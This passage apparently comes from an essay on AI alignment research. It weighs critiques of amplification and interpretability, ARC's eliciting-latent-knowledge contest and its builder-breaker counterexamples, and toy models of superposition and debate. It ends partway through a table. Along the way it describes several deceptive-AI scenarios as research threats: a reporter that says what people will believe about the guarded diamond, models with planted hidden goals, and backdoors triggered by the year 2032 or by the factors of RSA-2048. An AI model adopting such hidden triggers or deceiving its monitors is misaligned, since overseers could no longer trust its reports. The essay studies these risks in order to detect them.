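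Yudkowsky doubted that the good intentions of the copies would carry over to the group. He imagined copies that start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra within their one day. He thought a crowd of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives, only by executing a program that none of them understood and so none of them could steer. Like amplification, the Go program AlphaGo improves by learning from a slower, stronger version of itself, but it has an outside check that amplification lacks, because the rules of Go determine who won.

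Christiano replied that he had never relied on aligned parts adding up to an aligned whole. He thought misalignment came from particular kinds of optimisation, and he hoped to combine the agents without introducing them. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether thinking can be split into small pieces, and he wanted to find simple tasks that would test this. The question is still open. The debate experiments of 2020 met a related difficulty, since experts often couldn't break their knowledge into steps a layperson could check. However, Yudkowsky's example was about inventing something rather than justifying it.

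Yudkowsky's second objection was that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming one. A perfect imitation would have only that person's motives, which would avoid many dangers. But a program that plays Go exactly like a famous old master is harder to build than one that beats him, so Yudkowsky argued that a dangerously capable AI would arrive before a faithful copy of a human. One commenter later wrote that progress in language modelling had made this view look much worse than in 2018, and language models did learn to write passable human prose before they could outdo experts. Passable prose is far from an exact copy of a person, though, and Yudkowsky had also warned that an imitation which merely fools its readers can hide anything they can't detect. The difficulty of perfect imitation was still a false alarm as an obstacle to this plan, because Christiano agreed that perfect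 imitation was implausible and said he wasn't counting on it.

Without perfect imitation, Yudkowsky's third objection applies. A trainer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. Christiano accepted this and pointed to two problems he was already trying to solve: how to have a smarter overseer examine an agent's reasoning, and how to find the situations in which an agent would behave worst. He said that a proof that either was impossible would largely convince him that he was doomed. Yudkowsky guessed that together these difficulties would add about two years to the development of a safe system, a kind of estimate that such critiques rarely give.

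He also made a calculation that others could check, about a scheme he had heard from Christiano in which many AI systems predict what a person will say and researchers drop those whose predictions fail. Suppose a dishonest predictor moves one millionth of its probability onto harmful messages. On each honest sample, it does worse than a faithful predictor by a factor of only about 1.000001. After *n* samples, the odds in favour of the faithful one have grown by a factor of about *e*^(*n*/1,000,000), so reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes ln(1,000) million samples, or about 7 million. With a million predictors, chance can favour some dishonest ones by a further factor of 1,000, which doubles the number of samples to 14 million. Each sample takes one person a day of thinking, so the total is about 38,000 years of work. Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a fixed number of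 samples for each bad predictor. By then, though, he had become pessimistic about using large groups of predictors at all, so the calculation addressed a part of the plan he was already moving away from.

Christiano moved on from debate after the work on obfuscated arguments. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), he worked on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which aims to train a "reporter" that reveals what a model knows. Soares (2022) criticised this plan and about a dozen others in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*.

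Soares, also of MIRI, expected most of the plans to fail at what he called the sharp left turn, when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. He compared this to human history. Evolution selected people for having children, but they became capable enough to invent birth control, and most of their later abilities came from culture, which evolution doesn't control. An AI system might likewise gain abilities by some route other than training, and further training might then not correct it quickly. The reporter might also be unable to read the system's new concepts. Soares wrote most of the other side's lines himself, in imaginary dialogues. He warned that he had probably misrepresented people and said he had asked only a few of them for comments.

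Christiano answered that the argument was too vague to use. He had considered several ways a system could gain abilities outside training and had found real problems, but none fatal. He asked for a specific account of what such a system would be thinking when the reporter failed. Another commenter replied that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem might be the hard part. Christiano compared this to telling a cryptographer not to fix a known attack because the real difficulty is that security is hard. His group was still working on ELK when he replied.

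Soares's main prediction can't be scored. He wrote that he did not expect much more advance evidence than there already was, so how well a model behaves in 2026 is only weak evidence for or against him. He was more specific about interpretability. He wanted far more work on it, but thought researchers were pursuing goals much easier than understanding an alien mind well enough to rebuild it, and that they could make progress without ever reaching that understanding.

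### Objections to interpretability

Casper (scasper, 2023) made a more practical complaint in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, which began a series of posts arguing that interpretability tools were doing little for engineers with real problems. He thought researchers picked their best examples by hand, worked on toy tasks, depended on human effort that wouldn't scale, and seldom did anything useful that a simpler method couldn't do. He warned people working on ELK not to reinvent linear probing, and told the field not to judge a difficult method more leniently than an easy one. Casper had also helped build a test for interpretability tools, which he discussed on Filan's podcast (Filan, 2023). It hides Trojans, which are secret triggers for bad behaviour, in neural networks and checks whether the tools can find them.

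Six months later, Segerie (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) went further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Neel Nanda had listed twenty theories of impact for interpretability, which are accounts of how the research would reduce harm from AI, and Segerie rejected nearly all of them. He argued that other methods could probably achieve any goal of interpretability better, because a method built for one purpose beats a method meant to serve many. He doubted that interpretability would help to predict future systems, because it had so far mostly explained behaviour after the fact, and he thought that using it to audit models for deception was out of reach. He acknowledged that he had erred towards claims that were too strong.

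Both critics published before the first papers on SAEs for language models. In 2025, tests by Kantamneni and colleagues and others largely supported them: SAEs mostly lost to linear probes and simple prompting. The results confirm Casper's complaint more clearly than Segerie's rule. Linear probes also read a model's internal activations, so their success shows only that researchers can do without SAEs. Only the prompting results show that researchers can sometimes do without looking inside the model at all.

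Segerie's claim about auditing held up less well. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss interpretability*, a September 2023 debate with Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, he opened by claiming that auditing models with interpretability was out of reach. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, with sparse autoencoders among their tools, but the teams also used other methods, and the experimenters had planted the goal. In a larger trial, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, AI investigators did best with tools that examined only the models' outputs. Interpretability tools helped with the easiest models and often made results worse on harder ones. So Segerie was wrong that interpretability can't contribute to an audit, but he may be right that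 other tools are usually better.

### Casper's numerical predictions

In May 2024 Casper published probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might contain. Their full wording is on the page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. After Templeton and colleagues published the paper, Casper himself scored it against his predictions in *EIS XIII*.

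| Predicted content of the paper | Probability | In the paper? |
|---|---|---|
| People judge by eye whether units make sense | 99% | Yes |
| Edits using hand-picked units | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task | 80% | Yes |
| Repair of a harmful behaviour seen in the SAE's training data, as well as rival methods can | 25% | No |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE that beats standard methods | 20% | No |
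| Evidence that the SAE removes abilities absent from its training data | 20% | No |
| Detection of unusual inputs | 15% | No |
| Training against attacks on the SAE's units | 10% | No |
| Repair of a new fault absent from the SAE's training data | 5% | No |
| Arbitrary edits that nobody picked in advance | 5% | No |

Every outcome that Casper rated above 50% happened, and none that he rated below 50% did. His average squared error was 0.022, compared with 0.25 for someone who says 50% every time. He had called the first three predictions safe because earlier interpretability work had already done such things, so the other seven are a better test. He gave those an average probability of 14%, and none happened.

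Casper also gave the paper a score of −0.74. For each prediction that came true, he added 1 minus the probability he had given it, and for each that did not, he subtracted the probability. The total equals the number of predicted things the paper did minus the number he had expected, or 3 − 3.74. It measures whether the paper met his expectations, not how good a forecaster he was.

These forecasts were about the contents of a paper, so a "no" can mean that a method failed, that nobody tried it or that the team had other priorities. One reader replied that showing SAEs could work on a large model mattered in itself, and that outsiders could run the missing comparisons but not the scaling experiment. When asked whether the paper's steering examples counted as practical, Casper answered that the team had chosen the edits to suit the method and had not compared them with anything. The market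 was on whether people would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved to "no" in June 2025, after its creator had invited objections. This result is also weak evidence, because a "yes" required at least five of the seven hard ones.

Casper had identified the obstacle in 2023, but he became more optimistic later in 2024. He gave a 60% chance that the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would repair a harmful behaviour as well as standard methods could. Nanda had opened a forecasting question on whether dictionary learning would beat baselines at a practical task within a year, and Casper called its forecast of 63% surprisingly low. The negative results came a few months later, in February and March 2025.

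Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected at the time that Casper's criterion, "the next paper", was an unreliable way to settle a prediction because it depends on what a team decides to publish together. He recommended using dates instead. His own team later released its negative results as informal notes, which Smith and colleagues had not considered a good fit for a paper, so Casper's criterion could have missed the most important result of the year.

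### Hits, false alarms and open claims

| Critic | Predicted obstacle | Result by 2026 | Did the plan change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2018 | Many small agents can't safely do research that none of them understands | Undecided | Yes, but after the work on debate |
| Yudkowsky, 2018 | Faithful imitation is harder than superior performance | False alarm for this plan | No, the plan didn't rely on it |
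| Yudkowsky, 2018 | Training can't exclude hidden extras, which adds about two years | Undecided | No, Christiano was already working on it |
| Yudkowsky, 2018 | Removing bad predictors takes about 14 million samples | Undecided, and no longer relevant | Christiano had already turned away from the method |
| Soares, 2022 | Good behaviour breaks down when abilities suddenly widen | Undecided | No |
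| Soares, 2022 | Interpretability aims too low to reshape an advanced AI | Hit so far | Some researchers lowered their aims further |
| Casper, 2023 | Interpretability tools won't compete with simpler methods | Hit for SAEs on most tasks tested in 2025 | Yes at DeepMind, after its own tests |
| Casper, May 2024 | The next SAE paper will show no competitive use | Hit | No |
| Segerie, 2023 | Other methods do better at anything interpretability is for | Partial hit | Yes at DeepMind, after its own tests |
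| Segerie, 2023 | Interpretability can't audit models for deception | False alarm for planted goals, otherwise undecided | No |
| Segerie, 2023 | Interpretability won't help to predict future systems | Undecided | No |

The correct predictions all concern interpretability, probably more because claims about it are easier to test than because of anything about the critics. Anyone with a laptop can compare an SAE with a probe, but nobody can yet test an argument about AI systems far more capable than today's. The table omits Casper's optimistic forecasts from late 2024 because they were about successes, not obstacles. Counting them would make his record look worse.

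No entry shows a group changing its plan because of a critique alone. DeepMind deprioritized SAEs after running its own experiments. Anthropic continued, and its *Circuits Updates* of July 2024 include Chris Olah's own list of the next five hurdles. A year earlier, he would have put superposition first. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, May 2026) describes dictionary features and probe directions side by side as routine tools. Critics may still have influenced the choice of experiments. Casper praised the rules of Nanda's forecasting question, which required SAEs to beat other methods, and guessed that Nanda's team was already running such tests.

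### What four remembered critiques can show

People still discuss these critiques partly because some of them came true. LessWrong, the forum behind much of this debate, holds a yearly review to select the posts that have held up best, and Segerie's post is now labelled "Best of LessWrong 2023". If a post from the same month had predicted that SAEs would never work on a large model, it would have been wrong within a year, and few people would remember it. Four famous critiques can show that critics sometimes identify an obstacle early, but estimating how often they do would require all the critiques from a given period, chosen without knowledge of the outcome.

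The critics weren't independent either. Segerie thanked Casper and Nanda for comments on his draft, although the draft criticized Nanda's list. Casper and Nanda later co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with several Anthropic researchers. Casper had been an intern with Daniel Filan, who had told Olah in a comment that he doubted inspecting neurons by hand would scale. Casper and Segerie both say that simpler methods will win, but they may be repeating one argument that circulated among a few dozen people.

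Foresight is hardest to distinguish from general pessimism. Suppose ten plans each face five possible obstacles, and eight of the plans fail, each because of one obstacle. A critic who says that all ten will fail is right eight times, but so is anyone who knows how often plans fail, and the planners still don't know what to fix. A critic who names one obstacle per plan and gets four of the eight right looks less accurate, but random guesses would get only one or two, so this critic knows something about the individual plans. Soares is closer to the first critic, because his post raises the same objection to almost every plan. But he praised John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, which looks for concepts that any intelligent system would form, for addressing the right problem, though he didn't expect it to succeed.

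### Would these critiques have stopped useful work?

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, strongly disagreed with Segerie in the comments. He thought Segerie was reasoning about new science in the wrong way, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. The timing gives this objection some support, since the first two papers on SAEs for language models appeared within about two months of Segerie's publishing on 17 August 2023. If everyone had taken Segerie's advice, nobody would have found the features in Claude 3 Sonnet or learned in 2025 where SAEs fall short.

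Others objected that the case against interpretability was too sweeping. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* grants that a network could in principle hide deception so well that no inspection would find it, but argues that ordinary training will probably produce networks that are much easier to inspect than this worst case. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts suggests that even people who would rather improve models and wait to see whether deeper understanding is needed should hope that somebody else is pursuing it.

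Three of the four critics didn't ask anyone to stop the work they criticized. Yudkowsky recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Soares wanted more people in interpretability, and Casper listed six possible uses for SAEs and called the research worthwhile. Only Segerie wanted a large shift of effort, and a commenter complained that he had asserted the value of his alternatives without arguing for it. Nobody can say what the researchers would have achieved elsewhere, so it is uncertain how much was lost by continuing or would have been lost by stopping.

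A narrower worry is that comparisons with simple methods will drive out research whose value can't yet be measured. After DeepMind's results, a researcher from the project wrote that a complete and crisp breakdown of a model's activations should have done better. One reader disagreed, arguing that even a perfect breakdown might not make a much better classifier than an ordinary probe, so the test couldn't show whether SAEs had found one. By then the field was dividing. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a debate between Nanda's pragmatic programme, which measures progress on safety tasks, and Leo Gao's ambitious one, which seeks a full understanding of networks from the bottom up. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that a field trying to do both will keep only the work that beats the baselines. A team can limit this danger by using the comparison to decide what to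 claim for a method and deciding separately whether to keep studying it.

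## What builder-breaker exercises have found and missed

In a builder-breaker exercise, criticism starts while the plan is still a paragraph long, and each objection immediately leads to a new version. Most of the critics, by contrast, wrote about plans that already had a name and people working on them. Christiano made builder-breaker exercises his main way of working, usually taking both roles himself, and in 2022 ARC invited the public to join in.

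### The procedure

Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, wanted a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment. By this he meant an AI system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He works in a loop:

1. Sketch an algorithm.
2. Tell a story in which it produces such a system, or in which it costs too much to compete with unsafe methods.
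3. Add details until the story either holds together or contradicts itself or known facts.
4. If the story holds, repair or replace the algorithm. If no story comes to mind, make the algorithm more precise, which makes it easier to attack.

Christiano gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that he couldn't break with a failure story. He would also count it as a kind of success if the failure stories together explained why the problem can't be solved. Even an unlikely story counts until somebody shows that it is impossible. But Christiano keeps testing each story by adding detail, whereas a team in a premortem only lists reasons for the failure.

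One of Christiano's own stories about how an algorithm could fail turned out to be implausible at the third step. The algorithm would search for a model of the world that a person can understand and that predicts videos as well as the AI system does. In the story, the system simulates the world atom by atom and reads the video off the simulated atoms. The person's model would then need all the atoms too, and the search would leave out any further facts about things people care about, because they would make the model longer without improving its predictions. Christiano then noticed that no computer can simulate every atom of a world that contains the computer itself. But a simpler model built from concepts foreign to people causes the same problem, so he went back to repairing the algorithm.

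People don't always act on a story about how a plan could fail. Rohin Shah commented that people had raised a good failure story for amplification years earlier, when they asked how a group whose members each know only one language could translate between two. Christiano remembered discussing this at a workshop, probably in 2016. He replied that he had almost always been able to tell some story about how amplification could fail, but that until mid-2017 he had thought something like it might work without too many big changes, because the group might be able to do the necessary learning itself. Both were recalling events from years before, so the dates are approximate. If they are right, people had used the exercise to identify an obstacle about a year before Christiano gave up that hope.

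### One round in the diamond vault

ARC's standard example is a vault that contains a diamond and several cameras. An AI system, the predictor, is excellent at forecasting what the cameras will show. It may have information that a thief will take the diamond and feed the cameras a fake picture, but its forecast shows only that picture. ELK aims to extract the information that the forecast leaves out.

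The builder proposes training a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply training cases in which they are sure of the answer.

The breaker replies that two very different reporters would do equally well in training. One, which ARC calls the direct translator, translates the information inside the predictor into answers. The other, the human simulator, gives the answer that a person who saw the pictures would believe.

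| What happens | What the cameras show | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training cases are like the top two rows, where both reporters are right. If a faked case slipped in, people would label it "yes", which would favour the simulator. Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help either. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines a system that, when asked this, answers "yes" because the questioner is most likely to believe that answer.

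The builder may hope that training will happen to produce the translator, so the breaker has to describe in detail a world where it doesn't. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a case in which the predictor and the person each model the world as a network of linked variables. The predictor's network is far larger, and its variables don't match the person's. Translation can then take an enormous amount of computation, while the simulator needs only the pictures and the person's smaller network. Training that favours simple or fast solutions will therefore produce the simulator. This is a valid counterexample because nothing in it contradicts known facts.

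The builder next proposes training that rewards a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's state. The cameras show the same thing whether the diamond is safe or a thief has faked the picture, so the simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while the translator's answer changes. The breaker responds with a reporter that treats the predictor's state as a random number and uses it to choose among all the situations that would fit the pictures. Its answers vary without depending on where the diamond is.

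### The contest of 2022

In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes for proposals that survived its published counterexamples. It had condensed these into nine features of a hard case. One feature was that after tampering, there might be no further action that would reveal anything was wrong. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if ARC needed a new counterexample to break it. ARC would pay $50,000 for an idea that it hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new insight to break.

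An early round of the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest drew 30 proposals from 25 people, and the center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards to eight of them. By the end, the center had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but did not award the $50,000 prize.

ARC sorted about 90% of the submissions into families according to the counterexamples that defeated them. These were the main ones:

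| Builder's proposal | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | The reporter uses the state as a random number |
| Penalise a reporter that helps to predict what people believe | The reporter is a simulator so scrambled that nobody can adapt it to another task |
| Reward answers that are useful to a second AI system | The reporter hides a code in details nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon |
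| Require similar answers for similar predictor states | The predictor stores sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
| Let the reporter read only a few of the predictor's activations | It can take fewer activations to tell what a person will believe than to tell what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | The best compression may itself work by simulating a person |
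| Alter the predictor's state and check that the answers stay consistent | The reporter notices the alteration and treats it as a coded instruction |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | The predictor adopts a new way of modelling the world, and simulation is the easiest way to cover it |
| Let the predictor use a model of human reasoning as a helper | The predictor describes an invented situation that makes the helper do unrelated calculations |

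About one proposal in six won a prize. The share that got past the published counterexamples may have been higher, since a person with several good proposals received only one prize. Nearly all the counterexamples depend on the premise that simulating a person can be much simpler or faster than translating. If that is false of real systems, most of the counterexamples fail. Some also need extra assumptions. For instance, ARC wasn't sure that the compression in the table was computationally possible. The contest didn't test any of this on a trained network, and ARC had said in its announcement that the situations in the counterexamples might never come up in practice.

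Most of the submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and they were more similar than ARC had expected. This may mean that ARC had covered the possibilities well, but the contestants had started from the same report, with the same examples and list of failures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 197 independent attempts would be.

The judging also depended on how precisely people wrote. One contestant argued in the comments that ARC's counterexample didn't apply to his fifth proposal. ARC first replied that the proposal belonged to a different family, then admitted that it had misremembered and perhaps misunderstood the proposal, and asked for pseudocode.

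After the ELK contest, Mark Xu of ARC wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick for solving the problem, but had found nothing like a core obstruction. He put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at perhaps one in three. ARC had hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem was hard. Solving ELK was still the purpose of its research in 2025.

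### Explanations that no person reads

ARC's next approach relied on heuristic arguments, which estimate something without proving it, often by assuming that quantities are independent. For example, about one number in 14 near a million is prime. If a number's chance of being prime didn't depend on whether the number two below it was prime, about one number in 190 would begin a pair of twin primes. The same reasoning implies that there are infinitely many such pairs, which most mathematicians believe but nobody has proved.

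ARC wants a formal language for such arguments and a program that, while a neural network is being trained, builds an argument explaining why the network behaves as it does. People wouldn't be able to read the argument, but other programs could use it for two tasks.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task closest to the vault problem. In a July 2023 interview with Xu, Filan described it as a way to detect bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like. A program first finds an explanation for why the cameras show the diamond in a large set of cases where it is really there. If the cameras later show the diamond for a different reason, the program raises an alarm. This method doesn't require anyone to build a translator. But ARC conceded in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* that it effectively requires progress in interpretability, so superposition may be an obstacle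 here too.

Low probability estimation concerns failures too rare to show up in tests. If a model causes a catastrophe on one input in 100,000, a test with 10,000 inputs will miss the problem about nine times in ten. At a rate of one in a trillion, the test will almost certainly miss it. Over a billion uses, the expected number of catastrophes is 10,000 at the higher rate and 0.001 at the lower. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Jacob Hilton had won prizes in the ELK contest before he presented this work for ARC.

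### Obstacles that counterexamples on paper revealed

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in its plan. His posts describe several obstacles that could be found without an experiment. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he imagines a robber who uses tiny robots to attack a vault holding a diamond, and an honest AI system that builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond stays put, but for a reason that never occurred in the training cases, so the detector may raise a false alarm. Christiano had already discussed this difficulty in ARC's first post on the method. ARC's researchers disagreed about how strange an event would have to be to cause such an alarm.

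They proposed a repair in which a program deletes some of the system's planned actions and predicts whether the cameras would then contradict each other. Half-finished tampering tends to leave the diamond visible on one camera and missing on the other, whereas half-finished protection just lets the thief take the diamond. The counterexample is a robber who tries to tamper with the cameras while an honest system defends them. If the program deletes half of the defence, the robber manages to tamper with one camera, the pictures conflict, and the honest system appears to have tampered. ARC accepted this as a weak spot and had no answer to it when Matolcsi wrote.

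Christiano had also found a case that defeats simple versions of low probability estimation. A deceptive model could behave well until somebody shows it the prime factors of RSA-2048. Any distribution of test inputs people can construct today gives those factors an astronomically low probability, so the estimated risk would be negligible until somebody factors the number.

Another counterexample shaped the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program so that no realistic amount of computing can reveal more than its output for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC used the idea in 2022 to defeat contestants' proposals. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* now gives it as the reason to watch training and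 record new structure as it forms.

### Obstacles that came out of the work

In the first experiments on low probability estimation, a simple version of ARC's idea, loosely based on assuming independence, did worse than importance sampling, a standard technique that concentrates on the inputs most likely to produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton (2024) ran the experiments on transformers of one to four layers and reported them in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Matolcsi, in *Low Probability Estimation*, admired the research but counted it as a negative result for the agenda. The experiments were an early trial of a crude method, so they provide little evidence about how well a better one could do. A counterexample could not have produced this result, because both methods are sound in theory and the question was which one is more accurate.

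Anomaly detection had a different problem. ARC's researchers can describe their hope for it in English, but the *Mike's-Eye View* reports that nobody has turned that hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the work is mostly on hold. Other researchers have tried practical versions. The detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none did so on all of them.

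In trying to find explanations, Matolcsi (2025, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*) was most worried about what ARC calls empirical regularities. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does, and nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became president. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it also takes "the model behaves nicely when asked" as given, it can't be used to expose a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi recalls that the team kept postponing its hardest questions until it had dealt with these regularities, and that he gradually came to see them as the central problem. A breaker could have produced the one-sentence "Barack Obama" example on the first day, but Matolcsi needed months of work on the plan to see how much else depended on it.

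An ARC researcher replied that a narrower goal might avoid the problem, but on reflection agreed that no realistic application could. In 2026 a commenter who had returned to ARC wrote that the plan had changed. ARC now intends to explain everything that happens inside a computation and to take as given only facts about the data that comes in from outside, preferring the simplest ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, but the claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model. The commenter described the new answers as bolder and easier to refute. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to judge them.

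The newer plan centres on mechanistic estimates, which are made without assuming that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose someone wants the average score of the numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. They check 1,000 random numbers, of which 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Ordinary sampling estimates the average as 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from zero, since there is no known reason for either sign to dominate, and corrects only for the numbers checked, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is better here. If the unchecked numbers did have a hidden pattern, someone would need an argument about that pattern to correct the estimate.

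ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because the estimator needs a description of the structure that training produces. The *Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to understand one would be a serious warning.

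Matolcsi worried less about any particular counterexample than about nobody knowing what the planned algorithms would look like. That vagueness also weakens the exercise. Christiano had written that failure stories get easier to tell as an algorithm gets more concrete, so a vague plan can go unrefuted for years because it has too little detail to attack. Builder-breaker work also produced no estimate of how long the missing parts would take. According to Matolcsi, ARC's staff usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, while he gave it about zero. People who expect a plan to fail tend to leave, so those who stay are bound to be more hopeful.

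### The dispute over worst cases

Christiano favored worst-case stories mainly for their speed. It is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice, and extreme, simple examples are easy to reason about. The results also don't depend on a forecast of future AI. He accepted that his imagined systems were unrealistically simple, but doubted that a method that fails on simple reasoning would work on complicated reasoning. He thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming, and wanted experiments and other practical work to continue in parallel.

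Critics doubt that research should aim for methods that work in the worst case. When Xu wrote that ARC would keep aiming for a complete solution, a commenter called this a mistake that excludes the most promising directions. He argued that many different models fit the same training data, so any solution has to use some particular structure, which a method that must work for every possible model can't do.

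Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) proposed a version of the game that uses probabilities. The builder may argue that a plan will probably work, as long as every assumption is explicit, and the breaker attacks assumptions that are less likely than the builder needs them to be. In the comments, Demski gave the example of a plan that needs at least one coin to land heads. The breaker points out that they could all land tails. With ten coins, the probability of this is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if the result is a catastrophe, but with billions of coins the builder can ignore it. The breaker can also argue that one unlikely counterexample suggests many more like it, which together are too likely to dismiss.

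Demski also warned against reading a breaker's examples as forecasts. Alignment researchers often describe systems that seize control of their own reward signal, and readers conclude that the researchers expect this to happen, when they claim only that rewards can't rule it out. For the same reason, it isn't fair to score ARC's counterexamples as hits and false alarms. They show planners the holes in an argument, but planners need probabilities to know which hole to worry about first.

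Alex Turner (TurnTrout) objected that the game leads people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". He imagined an agent that has learned by imitation and then receives rewards for approaching a diamond. A breaker says that the agent may come to care about its training process rather than diamonds, and people conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning won't work. Turner would ask which training settings make that story true. He suspected that such an agent doesn't model its own training in detail at first, so the early rewards may attach to its concept of a diamond.

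Demski answered that the builder is free to make this argument, and that when a breaker uncovers a testable assumption, the next move can be to test it. Turner conceded that his complaint was about the game as he remembered people playing it, not about its ideal form, but ARC's contest was closer to the game he remembered. ARC asked for proposals that handled every published counterexample or explained why it was impossible, and it didn't ask how probable each one was.

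They still disagreed about what tests can establish. Turner suggested using interpretability tools to find the concepts that drive an agent's decisions before it receives rewards, then checking which of them the rewards strengthen. Demski admitted to a bias against such experiments, because he didn't see how to carry their results over to much more capable systems. He compared doing so to judging the landscape beyond a hill only from the near side.

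## What toy models and small trials reveal early

Turner and Demski disagreed about how much small systems can teach researchers about large ones. Researchers tested the ideas behind superposition, sparse autoencoders and debate on a small scale, and did the same for goal misgeneralisation, a failure theorists had predicted. One can partly judge the disagreement by checking whether each trial contained whatever caused trouble later.

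### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues asked whether a network would ever learn to store more features than it has dimensions. Their input **x** is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into *m* numbers and then tries to restore it:

**h** = *W***x**,  **x′** = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W***x** + **b**)

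Each column of *W* is the direction that the network assigns to one feature, *W*ᵀ is the same table of weights turned on its side, and **b** is a list of offsets. Training minimises the loss

Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ)²,

summed over all inputs and features, where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*.

With five features and two dimensions, the network has 15 adjustable numbers. When every feature is always present, it represents the two most important features in perpendicular directions and does not represent the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

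The smallest case shows why sparsity matters. Suppose a network has one dimension for two equally important features, each present with probability *p*. It can keep one feature and always guess the average for the other, which gives a loss of *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Or it can store one feature as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers. The ReLU then restores either feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When both occur, they partly cancel, which gives an overall loss of *p*²/3.

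| How often each feature is present | Loss if the network drops one | Loss if it stores both |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Half the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| One time in ten | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Storing both is better whenever *p* is below 4/7. This leaves out the offsets in the second arrangement, which could only improve that arrangement. Elhage and colleagues found a similarly sharp switch in the networks they trained. The switch never happens without the ReLU.

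*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same network but makes all features equally important. It distinguishes networks that store no more features than they have dimensions, networks that store more but still leave some out, and networks that store them all. A network's width and the data determine which kind it is.

Researchers could have run the 2022 experiment years earlier. ReLU networks were common by 2012, and Elhage and colleagues trace the assumption of sparse features to Olshausen's work in the 1990s. Olah's team could have run it in March 2020, when they named superposition as a problem. But the problem had already appeared in larger models before Elhage and colleagues built the toy model. They began the work to understand why some neurons in those models have a single clear meaning and others don't.

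Someone who ran the experiment without already suspecting superposition could easily have got the wrong answer. If they had left out the ReLU or used features that were always present, the network would have kept two features and dropped three, and they would have had experimental evidence that networks don't use superposition.

### Debates about a few pixels

The 2018 debate proposal included a trial on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a judge, a small neural network, to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen non-zero pixels. Two debaters then saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge and could not lie about a pixel's value.

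| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may change digits | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
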